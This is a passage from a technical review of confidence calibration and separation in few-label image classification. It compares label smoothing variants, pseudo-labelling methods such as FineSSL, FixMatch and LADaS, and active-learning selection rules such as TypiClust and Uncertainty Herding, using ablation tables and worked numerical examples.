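| No auxiliary classifier | 80.29% | 84.36% | 86.36% | 67.02% | 58.58% |
| Auxiliary classifier without smoothing | 80.48% | 84.40% | 86.49% | 67.22% | 59.49% |

Removing the auxiliary classifier, so that the main classifier's own confidence sets the weights, lowered accuracy by 0.15 points at N4, 0.15 at N25 and 0.30 at N100. FineSSL's accuracy at N4 varied by 0.24 points across three runs, so the N4 difference could be noise. Removing the class margins lowered accuracy at N4 by 3.74 points. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also barely changed across the smoothing strengths that Gan and Wei tried. So correcting cognitive deviation made little difference to accuracy on the dataset where they discovered it.

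On Semi-Aves, a dataset of bird photographs, the auxiliary classifier added 0.23 points when all the unlabelled birds belonged to labelled species. When some belonged to other species, it added 2.54 points, far more than the variation between runs. Without smoothing, that gain was 0.91 points, so smoothing accounts for the other 1.63.

In a second experiment with a similar result, Gan and Wei divided CIFAR-100 into 50 classes with labels and 50 without, and left images from both groups in the unlabelled pool. With five or ten labelled images per labelled class, removing decoupled label smoothing lowered accuracy on the labelled classes by 1.87 points on average.

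These gains fit the explanation that smoothed confidence identifies unfamiliar images better, but the ablation leaves another explanation open. Without smoothing, auxiliary confidences can approach 1 and the weights can approach 3, whereas the smoothed target caps most weights at about 1.5. Removing smoothing may therefore also double the influence of the whole unlabelled pool, which would do the most harm when the pool contains many images that the model cannot label correctly. Gan and Wei found that accuracy on CIFAR-100 was not sensitive to $\gamma$, but $\gamma$ could still matter on Semi-Aves with unfamiliar species. Retuning $\gamma$ for the version without smoothing would separate the two explanations.

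### Evidence that smoothing harms separation

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested label smoothing in selective classification, where a model rejects unreliable predictions by answering only when its confidence is above a cut-off. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and risk is its error rate on them. A model whose confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions well can lower its risk a lot while giving up little coverage.

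Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet, changing only the smoothing strength, and did the same with a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy when the model classified every input, but it always worsened selective classification, and stronger smoothing did more harm. At a 1% error rate, the smoothed versions of the ResNet-50 could classify almost no images.

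They then mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes, which the models had not trained on, and looked at the most confident 10% of predictions.

| Smoothing strength (ResNet-50) | Sketches among the most confident 10% | Error rate on those sketches | Error rate on those photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
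| 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% |

With more smoothing, the model ranked more sketches among its most confident predictions and got more of them wrong. The pattern was weaker in the vision transformer.

Xia and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradients with and without smoothing. If $\bar\pi$ is the true probability that an image belongs to the predicted class, smoothing adds

$$\varepsilon\Bigl(\bar\pi - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

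to the gradient on that class's logit. A positive gradient lowers the logit, so smoothing holds the logit down most when the prediction is likely to be right. With 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the extra term is 0.090 when $\bar\pi$ is 0.9 but only 0.030 when it is 0.3. Among predictions that start with the same confidence, the good ones lose more of it than the bad ones.

Other networks trained on true labels show similar damage. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that label smoothing lowered the AUROC of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 90.76% to 81.89%. Three other networks lost between 6 and 8.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the three networks with comparable results lost only about one to two points, so the effect depends heavily on the task. Most of the other training-time calibration methods they tested also reduced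 separation, and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found the same for many popular methods of detecting out-of-distribution images. Temperature scaling fitted on validation images made separation slightly worse, and even a temperature fitted on the test images themselves barely improved it.

Zhu and colleagues criticize methods that lower the confidence of every prediction, because this can bring average confidence closer to accuracy while making right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart by confidence.

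The damage from smoothing is partly reversible. In Xia and colleagues' smoothed models, wrong predictions tended to have larger top logits than right ones with the same confidence. Logit normalisation uses this by dividing an image's top logit by the length of its logit vector and ranking images by the result. Suppose two images each have a confidence of 0.5 across 100 classes. In the first, two classes tie, with logits 10 above all the rest. In the second, one class has a logit 4.6 above the other 99, which are all equal. If we centre the logits on zero and use Euclidean length, the scores are about 0.70 and 0.99, so the image with the tie ranks lower.

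Logit normalisation brought smoothed models close to unsmoothed ones but did little for the unsmoothed models. It also requires choosing which norm to use to measure the length of the logit vector. Xia and colleagues chose it on a validation set of 10,000 ImageNet images. That choice would be much less reliable with two held-out images per class.

### Do the findings conflict?

The two groups of experiments test different things. Xia and Zhu and their colleagues smoothed true labels and trained whole networks on them, so smoothing could change the features. Gan and Wei smoothed pseudo-labels and trained only a linear layer, so the features stayed fixed.

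The use of pseudo-labels matters most, because it removes the mechanism that Xia and colleagues describe. With true labels, 100 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, smoothing adds 0.495 to the gradient on the predicted class's logit when the prediction is right and −0.005 when it is wrong. A pseudo-label is itself a prediction, so as long as the two classifiers agree, smoothing adds 0.495 on every unlabelled image, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The auxiliary classifier uses unsmoothed labels for the labelled images, so the harmful difference doesn't arise there either.

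This explains why decoupled smoothing might avoid the harm, but not why it would improve separation. The smoothing may do so by stopping a linear layer from fitting every wrong pseudo-label. With hard targets, the layer's weights keep growing until even images that look unlike their assigned class get high confidence. Smoothing keeps the weights smaller, so the layer may be confident only on typical images. Gan and Wei didn't test this explanation.

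Their results on unfamiliar classes are harder to reconcile with other work. Xia and colleagues' experiment doesn't test unfamiliar classes directly, because sketches are shifted versions of familiar ones. But *FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) found that ordinary label smoothing weakened the detection of out-of-distribution images in every pairing of datasets tested. *FedLAS* also trained on true labels and let smoothing affect the whole network, so the conflict may again come from the set-up.

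The evidence that ordinary smoothing does not improve separation is strong because it covers several architectures and tasks and uses measures that depend only on the order of the images. The evidence for the decoupled version comes from one team and consists mainly of improved accuracy with unfamiliar classes.

### Penalising confidence on hard images

Ordinary label smoothing treats easy and hard images alike. In *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* (2023), Cui, Zhang and colleagues instead estimate each training image's difficulty before training and discourage high confidence mainly on the hard ones.

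Their estimate uses features from a pretrained model, CLIP by default. They fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class, and another to the features of all the images together. For an image with features $f$ and label $y$, the difficulty score is the squared distance to its own class minus the squared distance to the centre of the whole dataset:

$$r = (f-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_y) \;-\; (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(f-\mu).$$

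Here $\mu_y$ is the class centre and $\mu$ is the overall centre, while $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe how widely the features spread within a class and over the whole dataset. A typical tusker photograph might be at a squared distance of 2 from the tusker centre and 10 from the overall centre, which gives −8. A blurred one at squared distances of 9 and 10 scores −1 and counts as harder. We subtract the second distance because an image can be close to its own class just by being close to all of them.

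The scores agree with independent signs of difficulty. They rise when Cui and colleagues corrupt an image or give it a wrong label. A normally trained ResNet-34 misclassified close to 90% of the 500 ImageNet validation images scored as hardest using CLIP's features.

During training, the loss for an image becomes

$$-\log p_y - \lambda\, s\, H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength, and $s$ rescales the difficulty score to lie between 0 and 1. Spreading the probability more evenly raises the entropy and lowers the loss, so hard images favour lower confidence. Suppose there are 100 classes, $\lambda$ is 0.3, and all the wrong classes have equal logits. Then the best confidence is about 0.64 for an image with $s$ near 1 and 0.93 for one with $s = 0.5$. For one with $s = 0.1$, it is almost 1. Label smoothing would give all three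 images the same target.

| Training loss (ResNet-34) | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ImageNet: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.79% | 7.25% | 86.29% | 73.56% | 5.30% | 86.03% |
| Label smoothing | 76.48% | 6.36% | 86.00% | 73.69% | 3.99% | 85.28% |
| Same entropy term for every image | 77.32% | 4.09% | 86.32% | 73.68% | 3.72% | 86.15% |
| Entropy term weighted by difficulty | 78.58% | 3.41% | 87.50% | 74.11% | 1.60% | 86.53% |

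Weighting by difficulty improved all three measures on both datasets. The gain in separation was small, at 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on ImageNet, but calibration improved as well. The method was also much less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. On ImageNet, raising $\lambda$ from 0.10 to 0.30 increased the ECE from 3.72% to 33.26% when every image had the same penalty. With difficulty weights, the ECE fell from 1.85% to 1.67%. Most images are easy, and the uniform penalty made the model underconfident on them.

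CLIP was the best source of difficulty scores on ImageNet, with an ECE of 1.60%, compared with 2.70% for a transformer pretrained on the class labels of ImageNet-21k. Cui and colleagues warn that CLIP may be unsuitable for medical images, which differ too much from the photographs it was trained on.

The method would also be difficult to use with few labels. Cui and colleagues trained on full labelled datasets, whereas N4 on CIFAR-100 has only 400 labelled images. Estimating 100 class centres from them leaves at most 300 independent directions for measuring the spread within classes. A base-size transformer's features have 768 dimensions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the distance is undefined without further assumptions. Pseudo-labels could supply more images, but the wrong ones would distort the class centres. If the classifier were a tuned copy of CLIP, the difficulty scores would probably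 share some of its mistakes.

### Corrections in both directions

Some recent methods let smoothing raise confidence as well as lower it. FedLAS gives each training image its own smoothing strength,

$$\varepsilon_i = 2\varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta\, g_i\, n_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the adjustment responds. The quantity $n_i$ measures the size of the image's feature vector, in standard deviations from a running average. Strong features usually go with high confidence, and Bahavan and colleagues prefer them to the softmax output because softmax saturates near 1. A small network looks at the logits and sets $g_i$ to either 1 or −1.

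Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, $\beta$ is 4 and an image's features are one standard deviation above average. If $g_i = 1$, the smoothing strength nearly doubles to 0.098, which limits the model's confidence. If $g_i = -1$, it falls to 0.002, which leaves the model almost free to become more confident. The small network has no validation data showing which images the model is overconfident about, so its output depends on how the model behaves on its training images.

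The most relevant results come from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on two datasets whose classes look alike. One is a bird dataset with about 30 training images for each of its 200 species, which is close to the few-label range.

| Training loss | Birds: accuracy | Birds: ECE | Aircraft: accuracy | Aircraft: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65.62% | 26.90% | 68.01% | 25.62% |
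| Label smoothing | 82.74% | 5.36% | 69.21% | 20.53% |
| FedLAS with label smoothing | 82.33% | 2.85% | 73.17% | 12.38% |

The adaptive version calibrated better than ordinary smoothing on both datasets, though each figure comes from a single run. On birds, ordinary smoothing raised accuracy by 17 points, which suggests that the cross-entropy model trained badly. Much of the drop in ECE on birds may therefore come from higher accuracy.

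Results were mixed for networks trained from scratch. Bahavan and colleagues split the ECE into its overconfident and underconfident parts and found that ordinary smoothing reduced the first but increased the second, while FedLAS kept both low. But on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-101 had a higher ECE with FedLAS (7.48%) than with ordinary smoothing (6.08%). A version of FedLAS built on a different smoothing loss reached 4.51%, but training with cross-entropy and then fitting a single temperature reached 3.06%.

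Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, smooth predictions across similar images and leave the labels unchanged. Their method, NeSCal, finds each training image's ten nearest neighbours in the model's feature space and adds a penalty when neighbours receive different probabilities. This pulls unusually high or low confidences towards those of similar images.

Suppose two neighbours each have an 80% chance of being classified correctly, and the model gives them confidences of 0.95 and 0.75. Averaging gives both 0.85, which reduces the first error from 15 points to 5 and leaves the second at 5. If both confidences were 0.95, averaging would change nothing, because it can't remove an error that all the neighbours share, such as general overconfidence. Horowitz and Gal prove that averaging reduces the squared error only when the difference between the two neighbours'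 errors is, on average, larger than the difference between their true chances of being right.

### Choosing the aim

As Horowitz and Gal argue, a low ECE can be the wrong target for training because strong smoothing can lower it while making predictions less accurate and less informative. They select models by log loss, the cross-entropy on held-out images. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The label-smoothing loss lacks this property because it is lowest at the smoothed probabilities.

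In the reported experiments, NeSCal improved log loss over cross-entropy on all eleven main benchmarks but was least competitive on ECE. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest log loss of any training method in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. A single temperature could correct the overall confidence scale that neighbour smoothing had left wrong, but it couldn't have produced the better predictions.

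That asymmetry is a good reason to put separation first during training and correct the scale afterwards. Zhu and colleagues also showed that training can improve both separation and calibration. They averaged the weights from many points in training and trained the network against small disturbances of its weights. Both techniques steer a network towards weights where small changes barely affect the loss. On CIFAR-100, the combination cut a 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 15.71% to 3.41% and raised its AUROC from 85.00% to 87.24%.

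The combination also countered a late fall in AUROC, which could matter for long fine-tuning runs. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues saw accuracy keep rising in the last phase while AUROC fell. Gan and Wei trained their model on each labelled image 1,200 times at N4, so a similar decline could explain some of the overlap in confidence between its right and wrong predictions. Recording AUROC during training would show any such decline, but it requires held-out labels.

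The right aim depends on how the confidence will be used. Gan and Wei are right that separation matters more than calibration for weighting pseudo-labels. But someone who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right needs calibration, and strong smoothing without a later correction would badly mislead them.

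## What unreliable confidence costs in practice

When labels are scarce, pseudo-labelling uses a model's confidence to decide which of the model's predictions to train on, and active learning often uses it to decide which images a person should label next. Both can do worse than simpler methods that ignore confidence, but unreliable confidence is only part of the reason.

### When pseudo-labels do harm

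Gan and Wei prompt-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-10. With one labelled image per class, the model reached 68.41% accuracy when trained on the labels alone, but only 60.27% when FixMatch added unlabelled images. With two labels per class, FixMatch was much more accurate than training on the labels alone.

| Method | CIFAR-10, N1 | CIFAR-10, N2 | CIFAR-10, N4 | CIFAR-100, N4 | Food101, N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
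| Labelled images only | 68.41% | 78.54% | 86.94% | 64.18% | 61.42% |
| FixMatch | 60.27% | 87.31% | 97.43% | 77.10% | 74.92% |
| DebiasPL | 78.30% | 96.83% | 97.39% | 79.57% | 86.51% |
| FineSSL | 96.15% | 96.87% | 97.39% | 80.44% | 87.04% |

DebiasPL still filters pseudo-labels by confidence, but it also shifts each class's logit to counter the model's preference for some classes. FineSSL uses its class margins for the same purpose.

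The eight-point loss at N1 is suggestive but uncertain, because accuracy from training on the labels alone varied by 6.6 points across three runs. Still, four other pseudo-labelling methods, including FlexMatch, also did worse than training on the labels alone. These runs already used the lowered confidence threshold of 0.7, so the default of 0.95 would probably have made the methods look worse.

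Adding unlabelled images doesn't help if the confident mistakes are concentrated in a few classes. Zheng and colleagues found that FixMatch gave about 35% of its pseudo-labels to a single class on this task. Each class has a tenth of the images, so if the pseudo-labels covered the whole pool, at least a quarter of them were wrong.

### Class preference or poor confidence?

On CIFAR-100 at N4, FineSSL beat FixMatch by 3.34 points. Removing the class-balancing margins lowered its accuracy to 76.70%, slightly below FixMatch's, so the margins account for the whole gain. Removing the auxiliary classifier and its smoothed labels lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points. The margins worked mainly through the pseudo-labels, since leaving them out of the loss on labelled images barely changed accuracy (80.52%).

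DebiasPL's results support the same conclusion. On Food101 at N2, FineSSL beat FixMatch by 12.1 points and DebiasPL beat it by 11.6. On CIFAR-10 at N2, DebiasPL was almost level with FineSSL. But at one label per class, DebiasPL's accuracy varied by nearly 17 points between runs, compared with 0.13 for FineSSL.

Gan and Wei's ablation leaves out CIFAR-10, where FineSSL's gain was largest, but Zheng and colleagues ran an ablation of their own method, LADaS, on that dataset. LADaS corrects class preferences partly by comparing images with a language model's descriptions of the classes. It also trains on images below the confidence threshold, using a softened pseudo-label that puts most of the probability on the predicted class and divides the rest according to how well the other classes' descriptions match the image.

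| Version of LADaS | CIFAR-10, N1 | CIFAR-100, N4 | Food101, N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 68.84% | 76.09% | 76.89% |
| Softened labels for low-confidence images | 87.17% | 77.77% | 78.92% |
| Class-preference correction | 96.76% | 80.87% | 87.20% |
| Both | 96.85% | 81.25% | 89.15% |

Most of the gain from softened labels again comes from correcting the model's class preferences. On CIFAR-10, softened labels added 18 points alone but only 0.1 once those preferences had been corrected. The two methods seem to fix largely the same mistakes, perhaps because many low-confidence images come from classes that the model predicts too rarely.

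The ablation also tested the confidence-based score that should strengthen the class correction as the model learns. Adding it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at N1 from 78.03% to 94.94%. But in that version, by the published formula, the offset for class $c$ is

$$\log\Bigl(g\,\frac{l_c}{l_{\max}}\Bigr) = \log g + \log\frac{l_c}{l_{\max}},$$

where $g$ is the confidence score, $l_c$ is the average probability the model gives the class, and $l_{\max}$ is the largest of these averages. The term $\log g$ is the same for every class, so softmax ignores it. Unless the code differs from the formula, the 17-point gain must come from variation between runs. The complete method also multiplies each offset by a class-specific factor, so the score can have an effect there.

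### How pseudo-labelling worsens confidence

*Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) compared FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, which adapts its thresholds during training, against a model trained on a few CIFAR-100 labels. All three methods improved accuracy but worsened calibration.

They trace the damage to images on which the model predicts the same class for the weakly and strongly altered copies. On these images, training can lower the loss simply by raising the model's confidence. After some training, they made up more than 80% of the images that passed the threshold.

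Training pushes the model hard towards certainty even when it is unsure about the strong copy. With two classes and a confidence of 0.55, the gradient on the difference between the logits is 0.45 in magnitude. Minimising ordinary entropy would give only 0.05, because entropy is nearly flat around an even split.

The effect also appears in the logits. For images of one class in STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, the largest logits for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 after training on labels alone to nearly 12.5 after training with pseudo-labels.

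To reduce overconfidence, Mishra and colleagues penalise large gaps between an image's logits when the two predictions agree. They report that this consistently improved calibration and usually improved accuracy. This is some evidence that overconfidence itself reduces accuracy, although a penalty on large logits can also help by keeping the model from fitting wrong pseudo-labels too closely.

### Using votes in place of confidence

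Zhang and colleagues questioned whether existing pseudo-labelling methods are worth using with pretrained models. They compared these methods with PEFT on the labelled images alone, using six datasets that include textures, satellite photographs and retinal scans. The table gives average accuracy over 12 settings, with two label budgets for each dataset.

| Model and PEFT method | Labels only | FixMatch | SoftMatch | FineSSL | Vote of several models |
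|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 59.7% | 53.9% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.5% | 53.7% | 56.3% | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 48.5% | 46.8% | 61.5% |

Training on labels alone beat FixMatch and FineSSL in every row. SoftMatch, which gives images a lower weight when the model is less confident about them instead of discarding them, was the best of the existing methods, but it beat labels alone only with CLIP. FineSSL's averages combine very different results. With DINOv2 and LoRA, it reached 69.8% on satellite scenes with one label per class, compared with 48.6% for labels alone. On retinal scans with 80 labels per class, it reached 24.6%, compared with 48.0% for labels alone.

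The comparison may be somewhat unfair to FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues kept each method's default settings, which for FixMatch means the 0.95 threshold that Gan and Wei found too high, and they tried more settings for the labels-only models. But a poor starting point doesn't explain the losses, because accuracy on textures fell from 68.4% to 63.5% when they trained DINOv2 on the labels first and then applied SoftMatch.

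Zhang and colleagues instead train several models on the labels, pairing CLIP and DINOv2 with different PEFT methods, and combine their predictions for every unlabelled image. The models differ in how spread out their probabilities are, so averaging the probabilities would give the most confident model too much influence. The researchers therefore turn each prediction into a single vote and average the votes. They then train a new model on the results, with no confidence threshold.

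Suppose two models each give an image a 60% chance of being an otter and a 40% chance of being a seal, while a third gives seal 99%. Averaging the probabilities gives seal 60%, but voting gives otter two votes to one. If the third model is merely overconfident, the vote is the better guide. With voting, the new model's target is two-thirds otter and one-third seal, so the target's uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models rather than from their confidence.

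In tests on textures with three labels per class, voting consistently beat averaging either the logits or the probabilities. The benefit came from combining models, not from removing the threshold. Self-training on all of one model's pseudo-labels averaged 54.2% over the table's four rows, slightly below the 54.7% for labels alone, while voting averaged 61.1%. Voting requires several training runs instead of one, though Zhang and colleagues found that gains diminished as they added models and recommend two to four sources.

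### Why uncertain images can be the wrong ones to label

In active learning, a model trains on a small labelled set, a selection rule picks more images for people to label, and training starts again on the larger set. A traditional rule picks the images with the most uncertain predictions, such as those with the lowest confidence or the smallest gap between the top two probabilities, on the reasoning that labels for these images improve the model most.

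Labeling the images a model is least confident about works well with many labels but can do worse than random selection with few. A model trained on ten images learns only roughly where the classes divide, so the images near its boundary may be far from the true one. Low-confidence images also tend to be unusual, and labeling an unusual image teaches the model little about the rest of its class.

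Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that small and large budgets need opposite strategies. In their simplest model, 80% of images belong to an easy region and 20% to a hard one that takes ten times as many labels to learn equally well. If the error in the easy region falls as $e^{-m}$ with $m$ labels, the total error is

$$0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2},$$

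where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of labels in the easy and hard regions. With no labels yet, an extra label reduces the error 40 times as fast in the easy region as in the hard one. If random selection supplies the labels, the advantage switches to the hard region at a total of about 4.7 labels. By a total of ten, a label there is worth about 60 times as much. The numbers are only illustrative, but the switch happens because the easy region soon has little error left to remove.

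Choosing the most uncertain images can work poorly at small budgets even when the uncertainty estimates are reliable. Hacohen and colleagues tested this with an "oracle", a network trained on all of CIFAR-10's labels, and measured uncertainty by the gap between its top two probabilities. They then trained new networks from scratch, starting with ten labels and adding ten at a time. Networks trained on the images the oracle was least certain about performed poorly, even worse than those trained on images chosen by ordinary uncertainty-based methods. The researchers suggest ordinary methods do less harm because their unreliable estimates make them behave more like random selection.

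For active learning with few labels, that is strong evidence against blaming unreliable confidence alone, but it has limits. The oracle had trained on the images it scored, and its uncertainty describes a network trained with full labels, not one with only ten. The new networks also had no pretraining, so a pretrained model might get more from difficult images at the same budget.

Hacohen and colleagues' method, TypiClust, chooses which images to label without using classifier confidence. It groups images by features learned without labels, then picks a typical image from each of the largest groups that have no label yet. An image counts as typical if its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours is small. With ten labels chosen this way, FlexMatch reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10, 39.4 points higher than with ten random images. Ten random images cover about 6.5 of the ten classes on average,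 which explains part of the difference, but TypiClust also beat a random choice of one image per class.

### Moving from typical to uncertain images

A user rarely knows when a budget stops being small. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, propose a single rule that makes the switch gradually. It chooses a set of images $S$ to label by maximising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{x' \in S} k_\sigma(x_n, x'),$$

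where $N$ is the number of unlabelled images and $U(x_n)$ is the model's uncertainty about image $x_n$. The similarity $k_\sigma$ is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their features move apart, at a rate set by the radius $\sigma$. An image adds to the total if a labelled image is close to it, and adds more if the model is unsure about it.

If the uncertainty $U$ is the same for every image, the rule picks images that represent the whole pool. If the radius $\sigma$ is close to zero, each labelled image covers only itself, and the rule picks the most uncertain images. Uncertainty Herding moves between these extremes by adjusting the temperature and the radius at each budget.

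Bae and colleagues set the temperature by splitting the current labelled set, training on one part, and choosing the value that gives the lowest ECE on the other. The fitted temperatures were large when labels were few and smaller later. A large temperature makes uncertainty nearly constant. For example, take uncertainty to be one minus the gap between the top two probabilities, and suppose one image has logits of 4, 1 and 0 and another has 2, 1.5 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the second image is about seven times as uncertain as the first (0.77 against 0.11). At 10, the values are 0.98 for the second and 0.89 for the first, so uncertainty hardly affects which image is chosen. Bae and colleagues set the radius to the smallest distance between any two labelled images, which shrinks as the labelled set grows.

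The table shows the difference in average accuracy from random selection, in percentage points. Margin picks the images with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities. MaxHerding uses the same coverage rule without uncertainty.

| Dataset | Small budgets: Margin | MaxHerding | Uncertainty Herding | Large budgets: Margin | MaxHerding | Uncertainty Herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +2.5 | +0.1 | +3.0 |
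| CIFAR-100 | −0.3 | +4.1 | +5.5 | +1.1 | −2.2 | +2.1 |
| TinyImageNet | −0.2 | +2.1 | +3.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| DomainNet | +1.0 | +6.2 | +7.4 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet | +1.8 | +10.6 | +11.2 | +0.9 | −1.2 | +2.0 |

The CIFAR and TinyImageNet experiments used networks trained from scratch, while the DomainNet and ImageNet experiments used pretrained transformers. With pretraining, selecting uncertain images worked slightly better than random selection, even at small budgets, but selecting representative images worked much better than either.

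In an ablation on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling helped when the radius was fixed, but the method still only matched MaxHerding at small budgets and trailed Margin at large ones. It beat both baselines across all budgets only when it used temperature scaling and also adjusted the radius.

The temperature adjustment also relies on models being overconfident when labels are few. Pandey and colleagues' prompt-tuned transformer was severely underconfident, so its fitted temperature would be below 1 even with one image per class. That would magnify differences in uncertainty at the label budgets where they should matter least. Bae and colleagues either updated every weight of their pretrained models or trained a three-layer head on frozen features, so their results don't show whether the method suits prompt tuning.

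### Calibrated selection with CLIP

In *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Machireddy and Krishnan (2025) add a calibration term to the training loss so they don't have to hold out labels. Their method, C-PEAL, tunes CLIP with learned prompts or LoRA and selects the images whose predictions have the highest entropy. Each of its eight rounds adds as many labels as there are classes.

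For a training batch with $n_r$ right and $n_w$ wrong predictions, the added term is

$$\frac{n_r}{n_r+n_w}\,\overline{\bigl[-\log\tanh H\bigr]}_{\text{wrong}} \;+\; \frac{n_w}{n_r+n_w}\,\overline{\bigl[-\log(1-\tanh H)\bigr]}_{\text{right}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a prediction and the bars mean averages over the wrong and right predictions. It rewards high entropy on mistakes and low entropy on correct answers. A wrong prediction with an entropy of 0.5 contributes a loss of 0.77, while one with an entropy of 2 contributes only 0.04.

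The calibration term vanishes once the model classifies the whole batch correctly, because there are no wrong predictions to average and the weight on the right ones is zero. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues observed that the number of wrong predictions fell quickly after a few iterations. With so few labels, the term may therefore act mostly at the start of training, while cross-entropy can keep raising confidence afterwards.

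In the reported tests on four datasets and three versions of CLIP's image encoder, C-PEAL beat or came close to BADGE, a more complex method that also looks for variety among uncertain images. BADGE took 24 to 107 times as long to choose the first batch. But matching BADGE may be a low bar at small labeling budgets. In Bae and colleagues' tests at such budgets, BADGE ranged from 0.5 points below random selection to 2.0 above it, while MaxHerding beat random selection by 2.1 to 10.6 points.

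### How much better confidence could recover

Even if a model's confidence perfectly separated right pseudo-labels from wrong ones, filtering by it wouldn't replace the wrong labels with right ones. Suppose an unlabelled pool holds 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, and a model labels every cat correctly but calls 900 of the dogs cats. A perfect filter would discard the 900 mistakes and leave 1,000 cat labels and 100 dog labels, so training would still favour cats. Temperature scaling wouldn't correct the mistakes either, because it doesn't change which class the model ranks highest.

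On CIFAR-100 at N4, better use of confidence added about 0.15 points in Gan and Wei's ablation and 0.4 in Zheng and colleagues', out of total gains of 3.3 and 5.2 points. When the unlabelled pool included unfamiliar bird species, Gan and Wei's auxiliary classifier added 2.5 points, so confidence matters more when some images have no correct label. The benefit is least certain for CIFAR-10 at N1, where softening the labels of low-confidence images added either 18 points or 0.1, depending on whether LADaS had already corrected the class preferences.

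On the best evidence, calibrated confidence adds about a point in active learning with few labels. At small budgets, MaxHerding, which doesn't use the classifier's confidence, achieved most of Uncertainty Herding's gain over random selection. The remaining 0.5 to 1.4 points are a generous estimate of what calibrated confidence adds, because they also include the effect of Uncertainty Herding's shrinking radius. Confidence is much more useful at large budgets, where Uncertainty Herding beat MaxHerding by 1.3 to 4.3 points and MaxHerding did worse than random selection on three of the five datasets.
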